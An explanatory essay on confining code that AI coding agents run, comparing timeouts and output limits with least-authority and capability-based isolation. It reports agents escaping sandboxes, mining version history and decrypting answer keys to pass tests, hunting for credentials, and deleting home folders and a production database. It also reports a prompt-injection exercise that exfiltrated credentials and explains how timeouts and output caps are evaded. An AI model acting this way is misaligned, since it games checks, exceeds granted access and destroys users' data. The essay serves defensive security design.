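# Isolating untrusted code: least authority and operating-system confinement compared with timeouts and output limits

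## What untrusted agent code can do to the machine that runs it

Isolating untrusted code means running a program so that its effects stay within limits the program cannot remove. Code is untrusted when the person running it does not assume that it is correct or well-intentioned, whoever wrote it. The practice is older than AI. Web browsers run scripts from sites the user has never visited, and cloud providers run programs for customers who may be hostile to one another. AI agents have made isolation an everyday concern for individual developers. An agent is a language model plus the software that carries out the actions the model requests. A coding agent constantly writes new programs and runs most of them before anyone has read them.

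The execution boundary is the set of mechanisms that determine which effects running code can have outside itself. Builders of agents draw it in two ways. They can limit how long the code runs (a timeout) and how much of its printed text they keep or send back (an output limit), or they can limit which files, network addresses and operating-system functions the code can reach. Timeouts and output limits take a few lines of code. Limiting what code can reach takes more work, and whether that work is worthwhile depends on what the code could do without those limits.

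### How an agent comes to run code

A language model only produces text. It can propose a command, as OpenAI points out in describing its shell tool, but another program, called the harness, has to run it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run `ls` and report the result. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these calls.

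Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for a similar tool, describes a harness that keeps one shell (the program that accepts typed commands and starts other programs) alive between calls. This matters for security because files, settings and the current folder carry over from one command to the next. In the documentation's example of normal use, a user asks for a script that fetches a joke from the internet. The model issues three commands, which install a package, write a Python script to disk and run the script. By the end, the machine has downloaded and installed someone else's code, saved a program that nobody has read and contacted an outside server.

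Asking the user to approve each command, the obvious safeguard, has become less effective. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved roughly 93 per cent of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. In August 2026, Anthropic moved most of its subscription plans to a setting in which a second model approves or blocks commands in the user's place, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

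Suppose a user asks an agent to total one column of sales.csv, a file in a work folder. The model writes a few lines of Python, the harness runs them, and the script prints the total. The harness stops any script after 10 seconds and returns at most 50,000 characters of output. The user's account also holds a 3,000-byte private key for logging in to other machines, and the machine can upload at 100 Mbit/s. These figures are invented but ordinary (Anthropic's sample harness allows 30 seconds and 100 lines). The job needs only sales.csv, not the key or the network.

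### What a process may do, and why it may do so much

A running program is a process. It can compute freely in its own memory, but it cannot access the disk or the network directly. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls those, and a process must make a system call to use them. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. When the sales script opens sales.csv, it makes a system call that names the file. The kernel checks whether the process has permission and, if so, returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. The script then uses that number to read the file. It prints its total by writing to another descriptor, which the harness has connected to itself to collect the output.

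The permission check is the weak point because it does not depend on who wrote a program or what task the program is meant to perform. Every process carries the numeric ID of a user account, and according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, the kernel uses such IDs to decide which files and other shared resources the process may access. The private key belongs to the same user as sales.csv, so the script can open either one with the same kind of call. The kernel also checks user IDs when one process sends a signal to another, so a script under the user's account can kill the user's other programs, normally including the harness.

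The script inherits that ID from the program that starts it. On Linux, a program starts another in two steps. The first, `fork`, makes a near-duplicate of the calling process. According to *fork(2)* in the Linux manual, the duplicate receives the caller's open file descriptors. It also gets the caller's user and group IDs, but not its timers, so an alarm that the parent has set for itself will not go off in the child. The second step, `execve`, loads the new program into the duplicate. *EXECVE(2)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual explains that the real user ID stays the same and that file descriptors stay open unless a programmer has marked them for closing. The caller also passes in environment variables, which are named pieces of text that often hold settings and passwords.

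The script gets this access without anyone deciding to grant it. The sample harness in Anthropic's documentation starts its shell without specifying a separate set of environment variables, so the shell inherits all of the Python process's variables. If the application keeps its key for the paid model service in one of them, as many do, any command the model writes can print the key. Authority that a program holds only because of the account it runs under is called ambient authority.

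Inspecting each command before the harness runs it does not reliably stop harmful ones. Anthropic's sample check accepts only nine harmless-looking commands and rejects the more obvious ways of chaining them. But the nine include `cat` and `find`, so the check allows a `cat` command that displays the private key, and `find . -delete`, which erases the current folder's contents. Anthropic says the check is meant to catch obvious mistakes and that the real control is isolation. A better list would not solve the problem, because an agent that tests its own code must be able to start programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the harness can neither see nor control what a program does once it has started, so a permitted program can call a forbidden one. Operating-system controls cover every process inside the boundary,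 however it started.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic traces the harm that agents do to three sources. A user may misuse the agent, either maliciously or carelessly, for example by running a destructive command without understanding it. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were running on so they could decrypt its answer key. An outside attacker may attack through whatever the agent reads or connects to, using either conventional exploits or prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in the material it reads.

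A harness often cannot tell which of these causes it is facing. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. An attacker wrote the instructions, but a legitimate user issued them and the model followed them, so a defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes would not have detected the attack. According to Anthropic's analysis, a boundary that put the credentials file out of reach and blocked the outgoing connection would have stopped it.

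Attempts to judge intent can also fail in milder cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of the model that approves commands in the user's place. This classifier let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The sample is small and comes from the company itself. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

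A boundary restricts code regardless of intent. If the sales script cannot open the private key, then a malicious user, a blundering model and an attacker all fail to get it. A mistaken deletion affects whatever is in its path, whereas an attacker looks for gaps. Anthropic warns that more capable models, while making fewer errors, are also better at finding routes around a restriction. A boundary must therefore withstand deliberate attempts to get around it as well as accidents. Because the restriction is the same whatever the intent, it also cannot block unwanted deletions inside the folder where the agent may write without blocking wanted ones.

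It is less clear which source is the most worrying. NVIDIA's security team treats indirect prompt injection as the primary threat and leaves ordinary errors in the agent's output to the user. The incidents reported in the press in 2026 were mostly ordinary errors. That may only be because victims of accidents talk more freely than victims of theft, or notice sooner, and it would be rash to guard against only one of the two.

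### Four kinds of harm

Whatever the source, the damage falls into four kinds, and it helps to keep them apart because the mechanisms that stop them differ.

Code can use up the machine's resources. A sales script with a faulty loop occupies a processor core until something stops it. A program that keeps starting copies of itself can exhaust the number of processes the kernel allows, so Linux lets administrators cap that number per user or per group of processes. Code can also exhaust memory and disk space, and Anthropic recommends limits on both, as well as on processor time. Printed output takes up limited space too, because it goes back into the model's prompt, which has a maximum size. Most of this damage ends when the process does, but a full disk stays full until files are deleted.

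Untrusted code can read secrets. According to NVIDIA, the usual targets on a developer's machine are login keys in the `~/.ssh` folder, passwords for online services in `.env` files, and proprietary source code. This can happen even without an attacker: Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials to try. Even printing a secret usually sends it to another company's servers, because the harness passes the output to the model running there. Killing the process afterwards does not undo the exposure, so the owner has to replace the key.

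Agent code can change or destroy data, and it has often done so by mistake. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often the model had tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, at a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real one. This happened mostly where users had switched off the sandbox. A month later the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The agent was testing a script meant to block dangerous deletions. The script blocked them, but the test's cleanup step reused a variable that still pointed at the home folder and deleted that folder. Guillemot stopped the process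 too late, but most of the data could be recovered from other copies.

Code can delete many files quickly. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells an unverified Reddit post, since removed, in which an agent's cleanup erased about 55,550 files in under two minutes, including some 48,000 live working files. If the account is accurate, the cleanup erased around 500 files a second, a rate that would erase 5,000 within the sales script's 10 seconds.

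A script can do harm by changing a file, even if it destroys nothing. NVIDIA points to `~/.zshrc`, a file of commands that the Zsh shell runs whenever it starts. If a script adds a command there, that command will run later in the user's own session, outside any sandbox, even though the script has ended.

Code can also act on other systems, using whatever credentials and connections it finds. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, deleted the company's production database and its backups with one request to the hosting provider. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* puts the time at nine seconds and the loss at an estimated three months of data. The agent didn't have to break anything on the local machine, and its process needed hardly any processor time or memory. Code can also act on other systems without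 escaping its sandbox. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet from inside its sandbox. The researchers had deliberately given it network access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and they found no resulting harm.

Real incidents often combine these kinds. The PocketOS agent destroyed data by acting on another system. To steal the private key, code has to read it and then send it over a connection, and whoever receives the key can log in to the user's other machines. Severity is separate from kind. Anthropic grades incidents from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible change in the local workspace, 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all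 its source code. A runaway loop in the sales script would rank near the bottom of that scale, and a stolen key could rank almost anywhere.

Untrusted agent code can exhaust resources, read secrets, change or destroy data, or act on other systems. A mechanism in an execution boundary may stop some of these harms but not others, so each needs to be checked separately. For example, a mechanism may end a runaway loop but leave a private key readable.

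## Timeouts and output limits: how they work and what they leave open

A harness that runs arbitrary code from a model needs a time limit, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever finish. This result goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a function `halts` always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program that applies `halts` to itself and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. Either answer would be wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

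### Stopping a program that runs too long

The quickest method, which takes only a handful of lines, is an alarm inside the process itself. A Linux process can set a timer, after which the kernel interrupts it with a short message called a signal. A Python program can respond to the signal by raising an exception, Python's way of reporting an error, which ends the script. But the script runs in the same process as the alarm and can switch it off with one call. It can also defeat the alarm by accident. Code that retries failed downloads often catches every ordinary error and carries on, and it may catch the timeout's exception too. Even a harmless script may stop late, because Python responds to signals only between its own instructions, and a long calculation inside a compiled library counts as one instruction.

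A parent process can enforce a time limit more reliably than an alarm inside the script's own process. The harness starts the script as a child, waits for the agreed time and, if the child is still running, kills it with SIGKILL, a signal that no process can catch or ignore. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, requires, among other things, that any such monitor can stop the program and that the program cannot tamper with it. An alarm inside the process fails the second condition outright. A parent is better protected because the kernel keeps the two processes' memory separate, but a script running under the same user account can normally kill the harness before the time limit expires.

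The developer also has to choose whether to limit elapsed time, processor time or both. Elapsed time includes the time a script spends waiting, so a busy machine can push a correct program over the limit. Processor time counts only the time the script spends running on a core, so a script that sleeps for a day or waits for a server to reply uses almost none. A program that keeps four cores busy uses 10 seconds of processor time in 2.5 seconds of elapsed time. If the harness must return an answer by a certain time, the developer needs to limit elapsed time, even if there is also a limit on processor time.

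Linux can enforce a processor-time limit without help from the harness. Each process has resource limits, or rlimits, which the kernel checks and child processes inherit. *Running Untrusted Python Code*, a blog post about building a small sandbox, sets rlimits on processor time, memory and the size of any file the process creates. An ordinary process can lower its hard limits but cannot raise them, so unlike the alarm, they hold against hostile code.

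An interpreter, a program that executes another program's code step by step, can limit steps instead of seconds. GraalVM, a runtime for several programming languages, can limit both the number of statements a program executes and its processor time, which it checks at intervals. A step limit stops the same program with the same input at the same point, however fast the machine is. But the amount of work per step varies enormously, since one statement may add two numbers and another may sort ten million.

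Schneider gives a more theoretical reason to count steps. No monitor can guarantee that another user waits at most a set number of seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts a program. If the policy limits execution steps instead, the monitor can always uphold it by halting the program.

### Capping memory, processes and printed output

Most rlimits apply to each process separately. When a process forks, the child inherits the limits, but its processor-time count starts at zero. A script limited to 10 seconds of processor time and 1 GB of memory can start nine copies of itself, and the ten processes together can use 100 seconds and 10 GB.

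Control groups, or cgroups, close this gap by tracking processes as a group. An administrator puts a process into a group, its descendants join automatically, and the kernel applies one limit to all of them. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls that matter for agents. When a group exceeds the soft threshold `memory.high`, the kernel reclaims memory from it and slows its processes. If the group reaches the hard limit `memory.max` and the kernel cannot reclaim enough memory, it kills a process in the group, or the whole group if the administrator has configured it to. `cgroup.freeze` suspends every process in the group, and `cgroup.kill` ends them all, including any that start during the kill. Another setting, `pids.max`, caps the number of processes.

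Printed output needs its own limit. A script usually prints into a pipe, a small buffer that the kernel keeps between two processes, and Linux does not apply the rlimit on file size to pipes. A harness that reads everything and truncates afterwards can run out of memory on a script that prints without end, even though the model would have received only 50,000 characters. If the harness stops reading at the cap instead, the buffer fills up and the script waits until the timeout ends it.

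### A worked case: the HumanEval harness

OpenAI's *HumanEval*, a test of code-writing models, comes with a harness that combines most of these mechanisms. The test has 164 programming problems, each with unit tests that check whether a solution gives the right results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) generated 200 solutions per problem, or 32,800 unreviewed programs for one full evaluation. If one in a hundred looped forever, 328 processes would never finish without a timeout.

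Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for them, distributes an adaptation whose source code is public. For each solution, a parent process starts a child process. The child moves into a temporary folder, disables a list of functions, diverts printed output and sets an alarm. It then runs the solution with its tests. The child records "passed" if the tests pass, "timed out" if the alarm goes off, and "failed" with the error message if anything else goes wrong. If the child is still running one second after the alarm is due, the parent kills it. A missing result counts as a timeout.

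That extra second is there in case the alarm fails to stop the solution. The alarm raises an ordinary exception and fires only once, so a solution that catches ordinary errors can catch it and keep running until the parent kills it.

The child diverts output from Python's normal printing functions into a buffer that nobody reads. This looks stricter than a cap, but it doesn't cover `os.write`, which can send bytes straight to the underlying file descriptor. The child also sends error messages back to the parent in full, so a program can put a private key into the results by reading it and raising an error with the key as its message.

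The harness disables about thirty functions, including those that delete or rename files, start other programs and kill processes. This prevents accidents, such as a solution deleting the folder it is running in, but the process keeps the same operating-system permissions. Python's `os` module takes most of these functions from the lower-level `posix` module, where a program can still call them. The harness also leaves `open`, which can read and overwrite files, and the whole networking library available. A generated program can therefore open a private key by its full path and send it to a server well before the timeout. The harness also sets no memory limit, although its code has an option for one.

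The developers were probably aware of these limits. They warn in a code comment that the list of disabled functions is "NOT a security sandbox", and OpenAI strongly encourages users to run the harness only inside a robust sandbox. OpenAI also released the harness with the line that executes the generated code switched off, so that users had to find the warning before they could use it.

Chen and colleagues ran the programs inside gVisor, which places a software layer between a program and the host's kernel. Firewall rules blocked every connection except those that controlled the experiment. Their stated goals were to keep the programs from modifying the host or network, persisting there, reaching sensitive resources and sending data out, none of which a ten-second timer prevents.

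### Defaults in current agent tools

smolagents is Hugging Face's library for agents that act by writing Python. For version 1.25.0, Hugging Face's *Python code executors* gives the local executor a default timeout of 30 seconds and a cap of 50,000 printed characters. It also calls this executor suitable for untrusted code, on the ground that it restricts imports and built-in functions. For version 1.26.0, Hugging Face kept the timeout and the output cap but reversed the judgement. The documentation now calls the executor "not a security sandbox" and sends anyone with untrusted code to an executor in a container or on another machine. In both versions the developer can switch the timeout off.

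Gumloop, which sells automation built on agents, sets different timeouts for different types of work. Its *My Python Script Timed Out* (2026) lists 300 seconds for a Python script, 30 for a file search and 60 for a shell command. The agent can choose a different timeout for each shell command, which is convenient for long builds, but an agent following instructions from a prompt injection can also change the timeout.

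Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python, has a much finer set of limits. It is designed to run code that a model wrote and nobody reviewed. This code cannot reach files or the network by itself, but it can call functions that the developer supplies. At each call, the code pauses while the developer's program (the host) handles the call, then resumes. The documentation calls these pauses suspensions.

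According to Pydantic's *Resource Limits*, Monty's clock runs only while Monty is executing code. It measures elapsed time by default, but on Linux the developer can choose processor time instead. The clock stops during a suspension, so a minute spent in a host function doesn't count toward the script's time limit. If the developer has supplied a function that uploads files, a ten-second limit doesn't restrict how long the uploads take.

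Two optional budgets use this clock. The feed budget covers one piece of code that the host hands to the session, including every stretch between suspensions, and restarts with the next piece. The turn budget restarts whenever the host answers a call. Neither budget runs during a suspension, so a script could otherwise keep making host calls indefinitely. To prevent this, Monty caps suspensions at 1,000 per session by default. The developer can change that number but cannot remove the cap.

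Developers who leave the other settings at their defaults get less protection than they may expect. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, a pool of local workers (the processes that run Monty code) has no elapsed-time deadline unless the developer sets one. If the developer also omits both duration budgets, an infinite loop runs until somebody stops it. For untrusted code, Pydantic recommends setting at least one duration budget and a `request_timeout`, after which the host kills the worker. When a script overruns a duration budget, the host by default gives it one more second to stop in an orderly way before killing the worker, according to Pydantic's list of pool settings.

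### How limits miss their own target

A timeout can fail even to stop runaway code. When a harness kills a script, any processes the script started keep running. The script's alarm doesn't stop them either, because child processes don't inherit it. The harness can send the kill signal to the script's whole process group, but a process can leave its group with a single system call. `cgroup.kill` kills these processes wherever they have moved within the cgroup's tree. It misses only work that the script has passed to a process outside that tree, for instance by using the system's job scheduler to run a command an hour later.

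Timers inside an interpreter have a different weakness: they work only when the interpreter checks the time. Pydantic's technical page *Resource limits* explains that Monty checks every 256 instructions and, within certain built-in loops, every 64 items. Some operations, such as changing a long text to capitals, run without checking, so a timeout can take effect late. The delay is usually small because the memory limit also restricts the size of the text.

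Nested data can make the time between Monty's budget checks very long. The statement `x = (x, x)` creates a pair whose two halves are the same object, and repeating it 50 times produces a structure that takes up very little memory. But Monty compares such structures by following every path through them, and this one has 2⁵⁰ paths, about 1.1 quadrillion. At a billion paths a second, one comparison would take 13 days, and Monty would not check its budget until the comparison ended. Only a deadline that the host enforces from outside the worker can stop it sooner.

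The most common gap is that limits reset. Suppose a developer gives Monty a `request_timeout` of 10 seconds and no feed budget. Each host call resets the deadline, so a script that makes all 1,000 allowed calls can run for 1,001 stretches of almost 10 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes. A feed budget would stop the script sooner, but it resets with each new piece of code. Pydantic leaves the host to keep a running total for the session.

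Most harnesses that limit each call separately have the same gap, in that they don't limit the total across calls. Gumloop says that its limits do not add up over a conversation. A single request to Codex can trigger hundreds of tool calls, and 200 runs of the sales script at 10 seconds each would take more than 33 minutes.

### What ten seconds and 50,000 characters allow

A time limit that works exactly as intended still lets a script send out a lot of data. The machine in the sales example uploads at 100 Mbit/s, so a script can send 125 MB in its 10 seconds. The private key is 3,000 bytes, or 24,000 bits, so sending it takes 0.24 milliseconds, which is less time than opening the connection would take.

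The harness could prevent the theft by slowing the network only if it held the connection below 2.4 kbit/s. At that speed, a 1 MB software package would take almost an hour to download. That limit would protect the key for only one run. Over 200 runs, the script could send the key in pieces, so the harness would have to hold the connection below 12 bits a second.

The output cap does not protect secrets either, because they are short. Many access keys for online services are only a few dozen characters long. A cap of 50,000 characters leaves room for 781 keys of 64 characters each, or for sixteen copies of the whole private key. To keep a script from printing the private key piece by piece over 200 runs, the harness would need a cap below 15 characters per run, which is enough for the sales total and little else. The cap also applies only to printed text, not to what the script sends over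 the network or writes to a file.

Destructive actions need even less. The single request that deleted PocketOS's production database would have fitted within the sales harness's ten seconds.

### Why better numbers would not help

Schneider's analysis shows that choosing different limits would not solve the problem. He considers every mechanism that monitors a program's steps as it runs and halts it when it is about to violate a policy. Operating-system kernels and firewalls are examples. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps the program has taken so far, not on its future steps or what it would have done in another run.

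A monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks it, there is a number *i* such that any run beginning with the first *i* steps of σ also breaks it. A rule about who may open which file is a safety property, but a rule that no information may pass from a secret to an output is not, because whether information has passed depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule in its place, such as a ban on all sending.

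One of Schneider's examples is a policy that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. The monitor can enforce this policy because it receives a record of reads and sends, whereas a timeout measures only elapsed time and an output limit counts only characters.

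Suppose the sales script runs for two seconds and prints a 12-character total. A doctored version does the same but also sends off the private key. The limits measure the same values in both runs, so any rule that depends only on those measurements must permit both or stop both. A harness could choose to stop both. Schneider observes that a stricter policy always enforces a looser one but forbids some acceptable runs, and that in the extreme case it forbids everything. A timeout of zero seconds, for example, would prevent the leak by stopping every run.

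The theft makes the doctored version slightly slower, but ordinary variation in running time is far too large for a defender to detect the difference. When Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same programming task three times, it took 222, 259 and 402 seconds. An attacker could also offset the delay by saving a few milliseconds elsewhere in the script.

Limits also act at the wrong moment. The monitor in Schneider's analysis halts the program before the forbidden step, whereas a timeout fires after a fixed interval, whatever the script has done by then. Killing the process stops the rest of the run but does not undo any deletions, overwrites or transmissions the script has already made.

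A monitor that tracks reads and sends is harder to build than the example suggests. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the policy holds only if the monitor's definition of sending includes them all.

### What limits do well

Access rules do almost nothing to stop a program from using up a machine's resources. A loop that only computes makes no system calls, so a system-call filter cannot stop it. A script allowed to write to only one folder can still fill the disk. Some capability systems grant processor time like any other resource, but an ordinary machine needs limits to prevent exhaustion.

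Timeouts and output limits suit code that is buggy rather than hostile, which describes much of the faulty code that models write. A loop with a wrong exit condition isn't designed to disable the timeout, so a parent process that waits and then kills it will nearly always stop it. A timeout takes only a few lines of code, adds very little to the running time, and is worth keeping alongside a stricter boundary.

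Memory deserves the most attention of the resources that agents use. Zheng and colleagues recorded 144 runs in which Claude Code worked on real software problems inside containers without resource limits, 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash. Processor use averaged 13.2 per cent of one core with Haiku and 7.6 per cent with GLM. Memory stayed near 185 MB while the model was generating its next step, then jumped when the agent ran tests or installed packages. In the most extreme run it averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. A machine with 128 GB that reserves 2 to 4 GB per agent has room for 32 to 64 agents and runs out of memory long before processor time.

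A timeout does little to stop bursts of memory use. The bursts last only one or two seconds, and memory use changed by as much as 2.9 GB within a single second. A script could use all the memory on a small machine within about three seconds, well before a ten-second timeout stopped it. Only a memory limit in the kernel responds fast enough to prevent this.

That limit is hard to set. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB depending on the task, and the number of exchanges with the model barely predicted it. According to Zheng and colleagues, a hard limit set at the peak leaves over 90 per cent of the reserved memory idle, while one set at the average kills tools during ordinary bursts of memory use. Timeouts are similarly hard to set. Shell commands in these runs took 4 to 6 seconds on average, but test suites can take far longer, and a 10-second limit would cut some of them off.

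Killing processes also wastes work and time in this set-up. The agent runs in the same container as its tools, so when the kernel kills the container's processes, the agent loses its working context. Starting a container and an agent took 31 to 48 per cent of total task time. A harness that runs outside the container and kills only the failed command would avoid most of this loss.

Zheng and colleagues' prototype, also named AgentCgroup, gives every shell command its own cgroup and tries slowing or freezing the command before killing it. They tested it by replaying the memory use of three recorded runs at fifty times the original speed, with no live agents. The runs together needed about 1,233 MB and had 1,100 MB to share. The kernel killed one of them without the prototype, but all three finished with it, and the one with priority took 2.8 per cent longer. The measurements behind the test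 come from one agent program and one benchmark.

The prototype also lets an agent declare how much memory a command will need, and it sets the soft limit accordingly. This lets cooperative agents share a machine more efficiently. Hostile code can declare any amount, so the hard limit is still necessary.

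## Least authority and capability systems

The sales script can read the private key because the kernel gives it every permission that the user's account has. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, proposed the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user operates with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The sales script only needs to read one file and print its output, so under this principle it would not have access to the key.

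Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations. If a private key leaks and only one program could open it, investigators have only one program to examine. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended granting access explicitly instead of listing what to forbid, because a mistake in a rule that grants access usually causes a refusal that somebody reports, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access usually lets something through unnoticed in normal use. The HumanEval harness has this weakness because it relies on a list of disabled functions that leaves out `open`.

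### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes two meanings of "privilege". A program's permissions are the actions it may perform on things it can reach directly. Its authority is every effect it can cause, including those it causes by getting another program to act. Suppose the kernel stops the sales script from opening the private key but lets it send requests to a backup program that returns the contents of any file. The script has no permission to read the key but has the authority to do so, and someone checking file permissions would not discover this.

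A program's authority can also be smaller than its connections suggest. For example, a database program might answer the script's queries only with column totals. An auditor who knows only which programs can contact each other must assume that the database program could give the script all its data. Knowing how the database program behaves lets the auditor set a tighter bound, but that bound holds only if the program works correctly. The database program is then part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must all work for the boundary to hold.

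How much authority a program needs depends partly on how it receives its inputs. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, which copies a file. The shell passes the two file names to `cp`, which opens the files itself. Because the user might name any file, the least authority `cp` needs is all of the user's authority over the file system.

In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` the file descriptors. On an ordinary system, `cat` still runs with all the user's permissions, though it needs only the two descriptors for this job. A harness can likewise open sales.csv itself and pass the sales script a descriptor. The script then doesn't need to open files by name, so the harness can remove its ability to do so.

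### The confused deputy

Passing names around causes a second problem, even when every program involved is honest. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare later changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the operating system gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.

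The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers several checks the compiler could have made and finds a fault in each. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to it. A rule against BILL alone would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the rule whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first but became unsafe when Tymshare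 added the licence.

The compiler held authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use. Because file names were passed separately from the rights to use them, the operating system let the compiler write to BILL, a file the user had named, with a right that came from the licence. Hardy calls a program in this position a confused deputy.

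Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files. The rule for when a program could open a file had already grown to contain fourteen logical "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's solution is for the user to give the compiler a reference that both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it, instead of a file name. A user who cannot write to the billing file, BILL, has no such reference to give. The compiler holds a separate reference to the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. It therefore does not need to check whether the user may write to the output file.

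A coding agent is also a deputy, because it acts with the user's credentials on text from web pages, issue reports and other people's code. If a web page contains the path of a private key, an agent with ambient authority can open the file. An agent that can open files only through references it has been given cannot use the path, because a path alone does not grant access.

References do not prevent all confusion. Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that a program that tries every key it holds until one works can still use the wrong one. The agent that met a login error and went looking for other credentials did much the same. An agent that holds references to both a customer database and an outgoing mail service can also be tricked into combining them. The harness designer therefore has to consider which references to put in the same process.

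### What a capability is and how a program gets one

A capability is a reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. Miller and Shapiro trace the idea to a 1966 design by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn for computers running many users' programs at once. In that design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, such as read or write. The program refers to an entry by its position in the list, and the system keeps the list where the program cannot alter it, so the program cannot create a capability by making up a number.

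Unix file descriptors work in nearly the same way as capabilities. According to Miller and colleagues, the main difference is that the channel processes use to pass them on depends on ordinary account permissions. Linux uses the word "capabilities" differently, for a fixed set of broad powers. One of them, `CAP_CHOWN`, lets a process change the owner of any file on the system. Because each power is so broad, an administrator cannot use the set to grant access to a single file.

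In a pure capability system, a program can affect the outside world only by sending messages through capabilities it holds. It can come to hold one in only four ways:

- Whoever sets up the system gives it the capability at the start (initial conditions).
- It creates a new object and receives the only reference to it (creation).
- The program that creates it supplies the capability as part of its starting state (endowment).
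- A program that holds the capability passes it on in a message (introduction). The sender needs a capability to the recipient as well as to the thing it is passing on.

These rules make it possible to prove that some programs can never reach each other. In a diagram of the system, each program or resource is a point, and each capability is a line between two points. Creation adds a new point joined to its creator. Endowment joins that new point to things its creator could already reach. Introduction joins two points that the sender already had lines to. None of these steps can join two groups of points that had no line between them, so separate groups stay separate. If the sales script, its input and its output form one group and the private key is in another, the script cannot obtain the key by any sequence of permitted steps, however long it runs.

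The proof assumes that programs cannot forge references or read one another's memory. A kernel can enforce these restrictions between processes. Some programming languages enforce them between objects within a process, as *Object capabilities for security* (2006) describes.

### Narrowing a capability and taking it back

A program often holds more authority than it wants to pass on. It can create a small forwarding object and hand that over instead. Suppose the harness holds `sales`, an object that can read and overwrite sales.csv, and wants the script only to read the file, and only during this run. In Python-like code:

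```
def make_reader(target):
    def read():
        if target is None:
            raise PermissionError("revoked")
        return target.read()
    def revoke():
        nonlocal target
        target = None
    return read, revoke

read_sales, revoke_sales = make_reader(sales)
```

The harness gives `read_sales` to the script and keeps `revoke_sales`. When the script calls `read_sales`, the forwarder reads the file and returns its contents. The script cannot overwrite the file because the forwarder has no write operation. Granting only part of the authority one holds is called attenuation. The forwarder could narrow access further, for example by returning only the column the user wants totalled.

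When the run ends, the harness calls `revoke_sales`, which clears the variable that both functions share. Later calls to `read_sales` fail, even from other programs that the script gave the function to, because every copy relies on the same variable. Revocation does not take back data the script has already read.

In ordinary Python, this code would protect only against accidents, since a script can inspect a function's stored variables and extract `sales` itself. A secure version needs a kernel or language runtime that prevents scripts from accessing the forwarder's internals.

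Miller and Shapiro credit the forwarding pattern to David Redell, who described it in 1974. It has two drawbacks. The harness must use a forwarder from the start for any capability it may need to revoke, because it cannot revoke a direct reference later. Each layer of forwarding also adds overhead, although KeyKOS and EROS, two capability operating systems, reduce this by caching where a chain of forwarders leads.

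### Can capabilities confine a program?

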